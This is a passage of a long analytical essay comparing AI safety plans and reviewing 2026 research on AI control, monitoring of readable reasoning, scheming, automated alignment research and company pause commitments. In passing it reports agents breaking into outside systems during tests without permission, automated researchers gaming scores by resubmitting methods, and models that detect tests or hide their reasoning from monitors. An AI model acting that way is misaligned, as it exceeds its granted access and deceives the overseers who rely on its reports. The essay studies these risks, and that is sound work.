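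Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can settle the matter by estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to calculate it from. An insurer, by contrast, can calculate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

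They therefore prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. They call this approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would improve email filters and staff training, because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. They also favour early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. They support open models more cautiously, and want policymakers to improve their "readiness to change course".

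One weak point is Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how AI systems gain power. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable on less important work, so that a system with dangerous habits would fail early. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without anyone giving them access. A system that can take access without permission may skip the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

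*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. It still opposes heavy restrictions, arguing that rivals can match the most capable models within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. But it accepts that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A few months could be enough to repair critical software, though a delay that short may not justify permanent licensing.

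*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Resilience also assumes that people survive the shock and can still respond to it. Society can recover from even a very expensive wave of cyberattacks, but it may not recover from a system that people can no longer shut down.

In their latest statement, Narayanan and Kapoor take rapid progress more seriously than their critics might expect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and say that resilience "must become central." They also plan to test regularly whether AI systems can carry out open-ended research, to get early warning of AI that improves itself.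 In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the systems produced. The obvious next step is to decide what governments and companies should do if reviewers start accepting such papers.

### Planning without a fixed script

Planners in other fields have methods for making decisions when they can't predict the future. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed one, assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners identify the assumptions a plan cannot work without and ask which might fail. They then decide how they would notice a failure and what they can do about it in advance.

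OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents, for example, relies partly on models writing out their reasoning in a form people can follow. The table shows how a developer might plan around that assumption.

| Part of the plan | What it does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | States what the plan depends on | Written reasoning reveals most attempts to cheat |
| Signpost | Shows whether the assumption is weakening | The share of deliberately planted cheating that monitors catch |
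| Shaping action | Helps to keep the assumption true | Automated graders never see the reasoning |
| Hedging action | Prepares for its failure | A second team develops monitoring that doesn't need the reasoning |
| Trigger and fallback | Connects a result to a decision | If monitors catch less than 95%, the model loses access to the internet |

The 95% figure is only an illustration. The developer can fill in every row without knowing when the assumption will fail or what the next model will look like.

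Adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013, extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. Their work grew out of Dutch water management, where nobody knows exactly how far or how fast the sea will rise. A city might raise its flood walls now and keep land free for a new barrier, but wait to decide on building it until the sea reaches a certain level. Planners work out at what point each measure would no longer protect the city well enough and which measures could replace it, and they avoid early choices that would rule out later ones.

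They set the trigger well before that point. If a barrier takes 15 years to approve and build, the city has to decide at least 15 years before the old defences become inadequate.

These methods start from the uncertainty that LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A company using them cannot follow a fixed plan for reaching superintelligence, but it can still publish a conditional one. That plan can leave open how later systems will be aligned while stating what the company will measure, which results would make it change course and what it will do if no alignment method is ready.

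AI is harder to plan for than sea level rise, which is slow and doesn't change when it is measured. A model might do well on tests because it detects that it is being tested, so a developer should set its triggers early and avoid relying on a single measurement. It may also be a mistake to make AGI itself the trigger. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, specific abilities, such as breaking out of a test environment, would make better triggers.

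A company could also use the word "adaptive" to excuse changing its triggers whenever they became inconvenient. Anthropic's first policy was conditional, much as these methods recommend, but later versions weakened its fallback, the promise to pause. To prevent this, a company would have to decide in advance who may change a trigger and what evidence would justify the change.

### When preparation takes longer than the warning

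The case for waiting was stronger when people expected advanced AI to be far off. In an early exchange, LeCun said that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, replied that this was probably right and that people worried about AI had been saying so all along. Several frontier companies now forecast AGI within a few years, and some of the failures they warn about may leave no chance to try again.

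Even if AI develops as slowly as a slower forecast predicts, companies may have too little time to prepare, because some preparations take years. A company can add a rule to its policy in an afternoon, but protecting a model against the most capable state attackers may require new hardware, secure buildings and government help.

Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% within one year, 30% within two years and 50% within three, and that a security programme takes two years. If a company starts now, there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives before the programme is ready. If it waits a year, the programme finishes in year three and that chance rises to 50%.

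A quiet first year would not make the delay safe. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives during the next two years is:

(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 44%

The example assumes that the company can't speed up the programme, that a half-finished programme offers no protection, that starting the programme doesn't change when AGI arrives, and that the company won't pause if AGI comes first. A company that was certain to pause could start later, but several developers have weakened their promises to pause.

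Most importantly, the example assumes that the company learns nothing by waiting. This is unfair to people who think plans are premature, because their main point is that an early programme may turn out to be the wrong one. Suppose a programme begun today has a chance w of proving useless, while waiting a year guarantees the right one. The company's chance of having a useful programme ready in time is 70% × (1 − w) if it starts now and 50% if it waits. Waiting is therefore better only if w is above about 29%.

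The risk is probably higher for some work. A company that spent two years perfecting a method of reading language models' reasoning could lose most of its investment if LeCun's breakthroughs arrive. The risk is much lower for measures such as limiting who can copy a model, keeping records that nobody can alter, or practising how to shut down a training run, because those should be useful for almost any design. A company can therefore start on them now and wait for more evidence before committing to the rest.

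### What each side has to concede

Critics have to give up the demand for a complete plan, because no company can honestly say which alignment method will work on a system whose design it doesn't know. A company that admits it has no method for a later step, and promises not to go beyond a stated point until it has one, has given a better answer than a company that guesses. Critics also have to accept that a company may revise its plan for good reasons. If they treat every change as a betrayal, they give companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

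LeCun believes superintelligence still needs major discoveries, so he can consistently decline to plan for it in detail. But he should be able to say what would change his mind, such as a language model that could reliably plan its way through unfamiliar situations. Narayanan and Kapoor already want early warnings and a readiness to change course. They would have to accept that some means of changing course, including the ability to stop a training run and check that others have stopped theirs, take time to build and must exist before the warning comes.

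The companies that expect AGI soon have the weakest case for calling planning premature. Demis Hassabis can't consistently say that AGI is two to three years away and put off preparations that take two years. OpenAI can reasonably keep learning from each system it builds, but it would have to write down in advance which results would make it hold back the next one.

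## Minimal plans sketched by independent researchers and individual staff

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In January 2025, he tried to answer what a developer should do if AGI arrives before anyone is ready. He described *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) as a low-effort blog post and hoped other people would improve on it. He wanted AI companies to publish their own detailed plans, minus any secrets, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them.

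Hobbhahn asked what he should tell an AI company to do if it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it that delayed it by no more than three months. The three-month limit rules out stopping, which is the answer many critics would prefer.

### Two minimum goals

Hobbhahn defined AGI as an AI system that could replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss of ability. His median forecast was that AGI would arrive in 2027 and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. He thought people who expected slower progress should still give his timeline more than a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify having a plan.

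He expected a catastrophe by default unless the company achieved two things:

1. It secures its model weights and research secrets by the time a model can replace a top researcher. Hobbhahn asked for at least the fourth of the five security levels in RAND's report on protecting AI models. If someone stole the model, or the model copied itself to another computer, the company could not make sure that the copy stayed under its safeguards.
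2. The first AI system to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. A scheming model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

The word "successfully" makes the second goal easier to reach. A company could meet it even with a scheming model, as long as the company detected the scheming or kept it from working. It could then use the model for safety research and apply the results to the model's successor. Hobbhahn hoped for a century's worth of research in less than a year, but his plan mainly covers how to reach the point where that work can begin.

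He made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the help the company would get. Researchers would make no major breakthroughs in reading models' internal workings or in supervising systems more capable than themselves, but they would have somewhat better versions of their existing tools. AGI would resemble existing language models, though people might no longer be able to follow its written reasoning or trust it. Governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory but would not agree on major treaties, and nobody would be willing to stop racing.

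The plan still depends on governments more than these assumptions suggest. Hobbhahn expected the US government and military to protect the leading project from attack. He also listed further conditions he hoped would hold, including "sufficiently good international AI governance", trustworthy company leaders and no war. It is unclear how governance would become good enough without the major changes he had ruled out.

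### The two layers

Hobbhahn divided his plan into two layers. He compared it to adding brakes to a car before considering seatbelts or airbags, and thought that leaving out anything in the first layer would very likely be catastrophic. That layer has six parts:

- Readable reasoning: developers should keep building models whose written reasoning people can understand and which accurately reflects why the models act. He would accept up to twice the running cost for ordinary uses and five times the cost for high-stakes ones.
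- Monitoring: the company should be able to catch harmful reasoning and actions.
- Control: it should be able to get useful work from a model while limiting the damage the model could do if it were scheming.
- Research on scheming: developers should learn when and why it develops, and whether punishing a model for scheming removes the behaviour or only hides it. Hobbhahn suggested checking 100 million real responses to see how often something like it occurs.
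- Evaluations: the company should test what its models can do, how they tend to behave, and whether its monitoring and control work.
- Security: companies probably can't reach RAND's highest level in two or three years, so they have to choose which protections to build first. Their security teams should get new models about three months before the public does, and use them to find and fix weaknesses.

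If people can read a model's reasoning, the company relies mainly on monitoring, with control as a backup. If they can't, it relies mainly on control methods that work without readable reasoning, with monitoring as the backup. This is the most useful part of the sketch, because the company would know what to do if one of its main assumptions failed.

The second layer contains work that Hobbhahn considered important but less urgent. He thought developers should improve current training methods and continue basic research, but that it was too risky to wait for that research to succeed. He also wanted them to explain their safety plans to their own decision-makers first, then outside experts, and finally the public. He thought employees should know if their company's leaders are willing to take much bigger risks than the employees are.

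The last item in this layer is a safety-first culture of a kind he thought existed only in the military, if anywhere. He doubted that companies could build one in time. If companies had to choose, he wanted their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it.

Hobbhahn did not say what the evidence should be, so a company that followed his plan would still have to write its own stopping rule. The second layer is also an odd place for that task, because a company willing to delay for only three months needs to know when to use them.

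He admitted several other gaps. A company that refuses a longer delay might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. He had not shown that his defences would fail for different reasons, so the same model might defeat all of them. The plan also sets no safety budget or maximum acceptable risk. He thought each of its sections could be a 50-page report.

### Objections from readers

One commenter, whom another reader addressed as Akash, pointed out that the plan leaves safety mostly to companies and technical researchers. He thought it was reasonable to prepare for governments reacting too late, but wanted a second plan that made government action the main tool. Under that plan, people would demonstrate AI's dangerous abilities to senior officials, explain how AI could become misaligned, and prepare for emergencies. They would also work out what the other companies should do if one took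 an insurmountable lead, and how countries could check that others were following an agreement.

This is a serious omission, because Hobbhahn's plan ends with one or a few projects holding a system that can do the work of top researchers. Another commenter asked how countries would then reduce the tension such a system had created, and doubted that this was possible without governments. A third asked what anyone intended to do with an aligned superintelligence. A company could carry out every part of Hobbhahn's plan without answering either question.

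Rohin Shah, whose team at Google DeepMind wrote the technical paper described earlier, also objected. He broadly liked the plan but thought Hobbhahn was treating helpful measures as essential. Shah thought that if the first system to speed up alignment research had readable reasoning and the company monitored it, the company would very likely prevent successful scheming even without other controls. He couldn't see why anyone would expect catastrophe with one backup missing unless they also expected the full plan to fail.

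Hobbhahn accepted the criticism and replied that he should have said leaving out a measure "clearly exceeds the risk threshold" he was willing to take, a threshold far below certain catastrophe. If monitoring alone left a 10% chance of disaster and adding control cut it to 5%, control would not be essential for survival, but a company with a 5% limit would still have to use it.

Hobbhahn's answer makes the plan more reasonable but harder to apply. A company that believed catastrophe was otherwise certain would have to adopt every measure, whereas one trying to keep risk below a limit needs to know the limit and how much each measure reduces risk. Hobbhahn gives neither number, and few people could. Without them, two companies could follow the same plan and disagree about which parts they can skip.

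Other readers thought he had put too little effort into alignment. One argued that control "only works until it fails" and that competition might lead a company to keep using a model it had caught scheming. The commenter preferred training models to follow instructions from authorised people and remain open to correction, rather than giving them ethical aims that they might defend against their developers.

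Another commenter thought the plan focused too much on protecting a few leading companies' models. An employee can leak an idea for a more efficient training method more easily than a thief can steal a large model, and open models might become dangerous with only modest changes. Hobbhahn had included algorithmic secrets in his security goal, but even perfect security at one company wouldn't stop another from making the same discovery. The commenter put the chance that algorithms matter that much at about 80%.

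The security goal was also a long way off. One reader argued that Google already protected its secrets better than the US government did. Another replied that, according to Google's own safety framework, the company had not yet reached RAND's third security level, and Hobbhahn wanted the fourth by 2027.

### Other plans for other circumstances

Hobbhahn knew of two earlier lists, by Holden Karnofsky and Sam Bowman. He found both insufficient for the stakes but acknowledged that neither was meant as a full plan. In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky asked how a company might align transformative AI if it could build it very soon, with methods much like those already in use. In "The Checklist" (2024), Bowman described what Anthropic would need to get right before, during and after the period when AI systems take over much of the research. His list covers a longer period than Hobbhahn's plan, which mostly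 stops when AI systems begin doing that research.

Josh Clymer, who had commented on a draft of Hobbhahn's post, published "Planning for Extreme AI Risks" later the same month. It addresses a developer that takes the danger seriously, and includes a long, coordinated pause among the outcomes the developer might aim for. The company could work towards such a pause if it can't make its own systems safe, an option that Hobbhahn's three-month limit excludes.

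Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to D (2025) cover four levels of political will, because nobody knows how much there will be. Plan A is for a world where governments reach a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government is willing to act without one. In Plan C, the leading company is willing to use its lead over competitors for safety work, and in Plan D only a small group inside the company is trying to reduce the risk. The company in Hobbhahn's test is closest to the one in Plan C. Preparing for all four is sensible because the work that helps a few employees with little influence may be very different from the work that two cooperating governments need.

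### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more detailed proposal, also called Plan A. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. The project's *AI 2040* tells the proposal as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

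ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to temporarily stop developing new models, while people continue to use existing ones. Most other countries join them by 2030. Developers then resume work under a ceiling at the level of top human experts, which stays in place from 2035 to 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AI systems and verify that they are safe. If that work has succeeded, governments relax the ceiling from 2040.

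The agreement has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how it could in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments could direct all new chips to licensed data centres and inspect each other's data centres. They would use sales records and other evidence to find the chips already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of those chips, and that a country training a military AI on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

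That estimate also implies a limit on how long the delay can last. Training methods will improve until someone can build a dangerous model with much less hardware, and international agreements tend to break down. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to finish the work within a decade or two.

The plan relies mainly on containment for safety. Some of the human-level systems might be misaligned, but the AI Futures Project thinks people could keep them inside secure data centres and still get useful research from them. It doesn't expect this to work on superintelligence, which is why the ceiling comes first. Hobbhahn's plan similarly relies on containment, but the company in it has to make this work while racing its competitors.

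| Author | Timeline assumed | Delay available | Government role | Main safety bet | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | AGI in 2027 | Three months at most | Protects the leading project; passes few new laws | Monitoring of readable reasoning, or control if people can't read it | Leaders agree on what evidence would make them pause |
| Akash | Equally short | Depends on governments | Oversees developers, slows the race and improves security | Government action, in case technical tools are not enough | None given |
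| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act | About ten years | The US and China jointly limit AI and track chips | Containment of human-level systems while they help to solve alignment | Nothing above top human level until researchers can verify that it is safe |

Plan A has the clearest stopping rule in the table but also requires the most cooperation. Alexander acknowledges that the story assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as the AI Futures Project thinks they really would, including by cheating when it suits them. The story can therefore show what a wise American government might achieve, but not how likely the United States is to have such a government.

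Alexander argues that China has reason to agree to Plan A because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. That also gives the United States a reason to refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two months before Plan A, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and Dario Amodei's proposal in September had the same condition. Someone who thinks Chinese leadership in AI would be nearly as dangerous as losing control of it could reasonably reject a plan that gives up the American lead.

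Kokotajlo expects AI companies to object to other parts of the plan. It would make AI research public and help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, it would also give the public access to advanced models that companies now use only for internal testing. He told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and even with the delay, the economy in their story roughly doubles every year.

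The plan's last step may be its most controversial. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI systems are aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders, including the US president and China's paramount leader, would continue to make everyday policy decisions. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the cautious decade before this handover would keep the whole process reversible. Giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons would be much harder to undo, so a mistake in verifying their alignment could still be fatal.

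In *Plan A*, a follow-up post, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that the group remains very uncertain. He also points out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in as much depth, which makes contradictions in those proposals harder to find. This is a good reason to write plans as stories, because readers can see, for example, that Plan A depends on tracing nearly all AI chips, and can challenge that estimate. But the details in a story can also make an unlikely future seem more probable, even though each added step is another that could fail.

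### What has changed since Hobbhahn's post

Hobbhahn's timeline now looks somewhat early. He expected that in 2026 AI systems would do a day's worth of machine-learning engineering fairly reliably and sometimes produce research good enough for a leading conference. Reviewers rejected the papers from the open-ended research tests that Kapoor and colleagues described in November 2026, though a few tests don't rule out that some system meets his standard. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, which would give companies only a little more time than Hobbhahn allowed.

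His assumption about governments has mostly held. California made developers publish safety frameworks, which is the kind of modest change he expected. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown, which made the agreement in Plan A less likely in the near term.

Companies are now more willing to talk about delay than Hobbhahn assumed, but their actions are still within his limit. Anthropic, for example, has so far postponed its next large training run only from November to January.

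Hobbhahn also worried that heavy use of reinforcement learning would make models' reasoning unreadable. In 2026, Shah wrote that he had not seen good evidence that this happens by default. He thought it was natural for a model to start using some words differently from people, and this did not worry him if people could still follow the reasoning. He granted, for the sake of argument, that OpenAI's models were an exception.

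Several companies have adopted parts of the first layer, though not necessarily because of Hobbhahn's post. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, recommends hiding their reasoning from automated graders and relies heavily on containment during research. DeepMind researchers have published a roadmap for AI control and tests of whether the company's Gemini models tend to scheme, but the roadmap isn't evidence that DeepMind has built the safeguards it describes. The security goal is further from being met, since Anthropic still says it can't commit on its own to protecting its models against the most capable states.

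Shah is also reluctant to call DeepMind's technical paper a plan. He thinks it would be misleading but not wrong to say that the company has no plan, because people in AI safety now use the word in an unusually demanding way. In other fields, he argues, nobody expects a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure. He guesses that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, did not discuss at length what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. He may be right, but the example doesn't help his case much, because the Soviet Union opposed the plan, the United Nations never put it into effect, and a nuclear arms race followed.

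## Whether a plan can rest on AI systems doing the remaining safety research

Several of the plans described so far leave the hardest problem, aligning systems much more capable than people, to AI. A developer builds a model good enough to do safety research, checks that it can trust the model, and sets many copies to work on whatever people haven't solved. OpenAI's Superalignment team pursued an early version of this idea, Samuel Marks described it at Anthropic, and Marius Hobbhahn's plan mostly covers the steps before such research would begin.

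OpenAI is the most open about relying on AI systems to do the remaining safety research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the company's most urgent priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for building one and says such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." According to Fortune (2026), the system could set its own research questions.

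OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

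### The case for handing over the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks developers have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, though there are many ways to fail. If AI advances quickly, people may be unable to do enough alignment research in time without AI's help. He therefore wants developers to aim for an "alignment MVP", an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. MVP, short for "minimum viable product", is a software term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

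Supporters argue that research is often easier to check than to produce. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can check in a week. Similarly, if an AI system invents a way to make models lie less, people can train a model that way and measure how often it lies.

Automating safety research works much better for some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith expects experimental work to be easier to automate because researchers quickly find out whether something worked. They get much less feedback on conceptual work, such as deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it could escape control. Carlsmith would automate experimental work first and use the results to make progress on the conceptual problems.

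### Success on problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the easier kind in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Working with Anthropic, they built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and got a score from a separate evaluator. They could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

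(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The team combined the scores from three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the scores together, a method that left even one test unimproved got zero overall. The team also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

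For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test unknown to the automated researchers. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The team then gave 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150.

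The comparison favors the AI because the people each had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the winning automated method was the best of about 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what the companies need, which is for one model to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 60 hours, raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The result is encouraging for very small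 steps in capability but provides little evidence about large ones.

The main limitation is that people had already identified all ten failures and built ways to measure them. Automated researchers can't improve a score for a failure nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive heavy training on other tasks. They caught the automated researchers cheating in about 2% of attempts, usually by resubmitting a method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the team warns that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

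### Failure on problems without one

The same model did much worse when it had to judge its own progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

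The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' two papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the research.

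The agents had six days to work on questions that the researchers had studied for months, but both stopped with hours to spare and less than half of their model budget spent. More time would probably not have helped, because the agents couldn't tell they needed it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, they saw nearly all the same mistakes, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

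Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2026 AI could already do a useful part of alignment research, provided that people chose the problem and could score the answer. A developer that wants AI to solve the remaining safety problems is relying on it to do research that does not meet both conditions.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

A more capable model's mistakes could be more dangerous, because reviewers might accept the papers it writes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could convince a developer that a badly misaligned system was safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

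Bowkis and colleagues consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean putting a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the results. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at that kind of judgement, and that AI trained on human feedback will therefore learn to make some of the same mistakes.

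People working without AI would also make mistakes, but training an AI system to win human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. The AI's errors may also be unlike human ones, and some of its arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

A further problem arises when a developer adds up the evidence. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 1 to 4 to:

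(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096

The risk now looks like about one in 4,000. But copies of the same model may have written all ten papers and relied on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. If there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the real risk is about one in 50. The developer would then be underestimating the risk by a factor of about 80, even if each paper's reasoning is sound given that assumption.

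Later research might expose such a mistake only after the misaligned system was in use. Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that automated research must fail, and they propose ways to make it more reliable. One is to break difficult judgements into parts that people can check, though existing methods for this don't deal well with pieces of evidence that rest on the same assumptions.

Their argument also sets aside the possibility that the AI is scheming. Carlsmith considers this one of the main dangers, because a scheming AI could deliberately produce research with subtle flaws. OpenAI would try to detect this mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, but Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

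Relying on AI for this research is somewhat circular. Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn into new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". But developers need some of that understanding to know whether they can trust the AI helping them. They could get around this by giving a weaker model only work that people can check, then harder work as their methods improve. That takes time, and they may have less of it if research is automated.

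### How little time there may be

An AI system that can do safety research can also make AI more capable, and it will probably be better at capability research because the results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Pachocki also points out that advances in alignment have usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, developers could monitor models' reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in writing.

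Twenty-two researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress in months or less. A few thousand people now do frontier AI research. Chan and colleagues argue that automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, because developers can run many copies of an AI system at once.

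Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends partly on the returns to research effort, which the paper calls r. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research ability to speed up the next. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董, 2026) reports that the paper cites central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If research were fully automated and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

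At that speed, five years of progress at today's pace would happen in the six months that Anthropic needed for its first misalignment safety case. AI could speed up the analysis too, but then people would depend on AI for the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues think people are least able to check. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that people might have little or no oversight of automated research.

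The estimate is uncertain. InfoCom reports that the paper says hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that the most extreme form of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. That form requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink rapidly towards zero, so a compulsory wait between generations, like the one Dario Amodei proposes, would prevent it. But Ord also describes growth that speeds up continually without becoming that extreme, and it could still be too fast for safety research. Ord notes that AI may speed up capabilities more than safety research or a company's own deliberation.

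### What would settle it

To show that leaving the remaining safety research to AI systems is a plan rather than a way to postpone the problem, developers need more than a very capable automated researcher. They also need to know whether people can tell its good alignment research from its bad research, which they can test before superintelligence exists.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that a developer could combine. The developer could give an AI system difficult research problems that people solved after the system's training data ended, so that only the developer knows the answers. A separate team could have another AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and AI-assisted reviewers could try to find them. Some reviewers should be non-experts, because they are in roughly the position that experts will be in when AI surpasses them.

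The results would be most convincing if reviewers found nearly all the planted errors, their confidence matched how often they were right, and both remained true as the gap between reviewer and AI widened. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted errors, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1% of similar errors. This would not cover kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant, so the developer would need to keep adding new kinds.

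If the reviewers instead became more confident but no more accurate as the AI improved, that would be good evidence against handing over the research. A developer that went ahead anyway would be postponing the problem. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. *Research acceleration* gives a date for the automated researcher, but no test that its alignment research has to pass before OpenAI relies on it.

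## Whether commitments held when they were tested in 2026

Until 2026, outsiders could judge promises to slow down or stop mostly by their wording. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI built a model that reached the highest danger level in its own policy. The companies then had to decide whether to stop work they wanted to continue.

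### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

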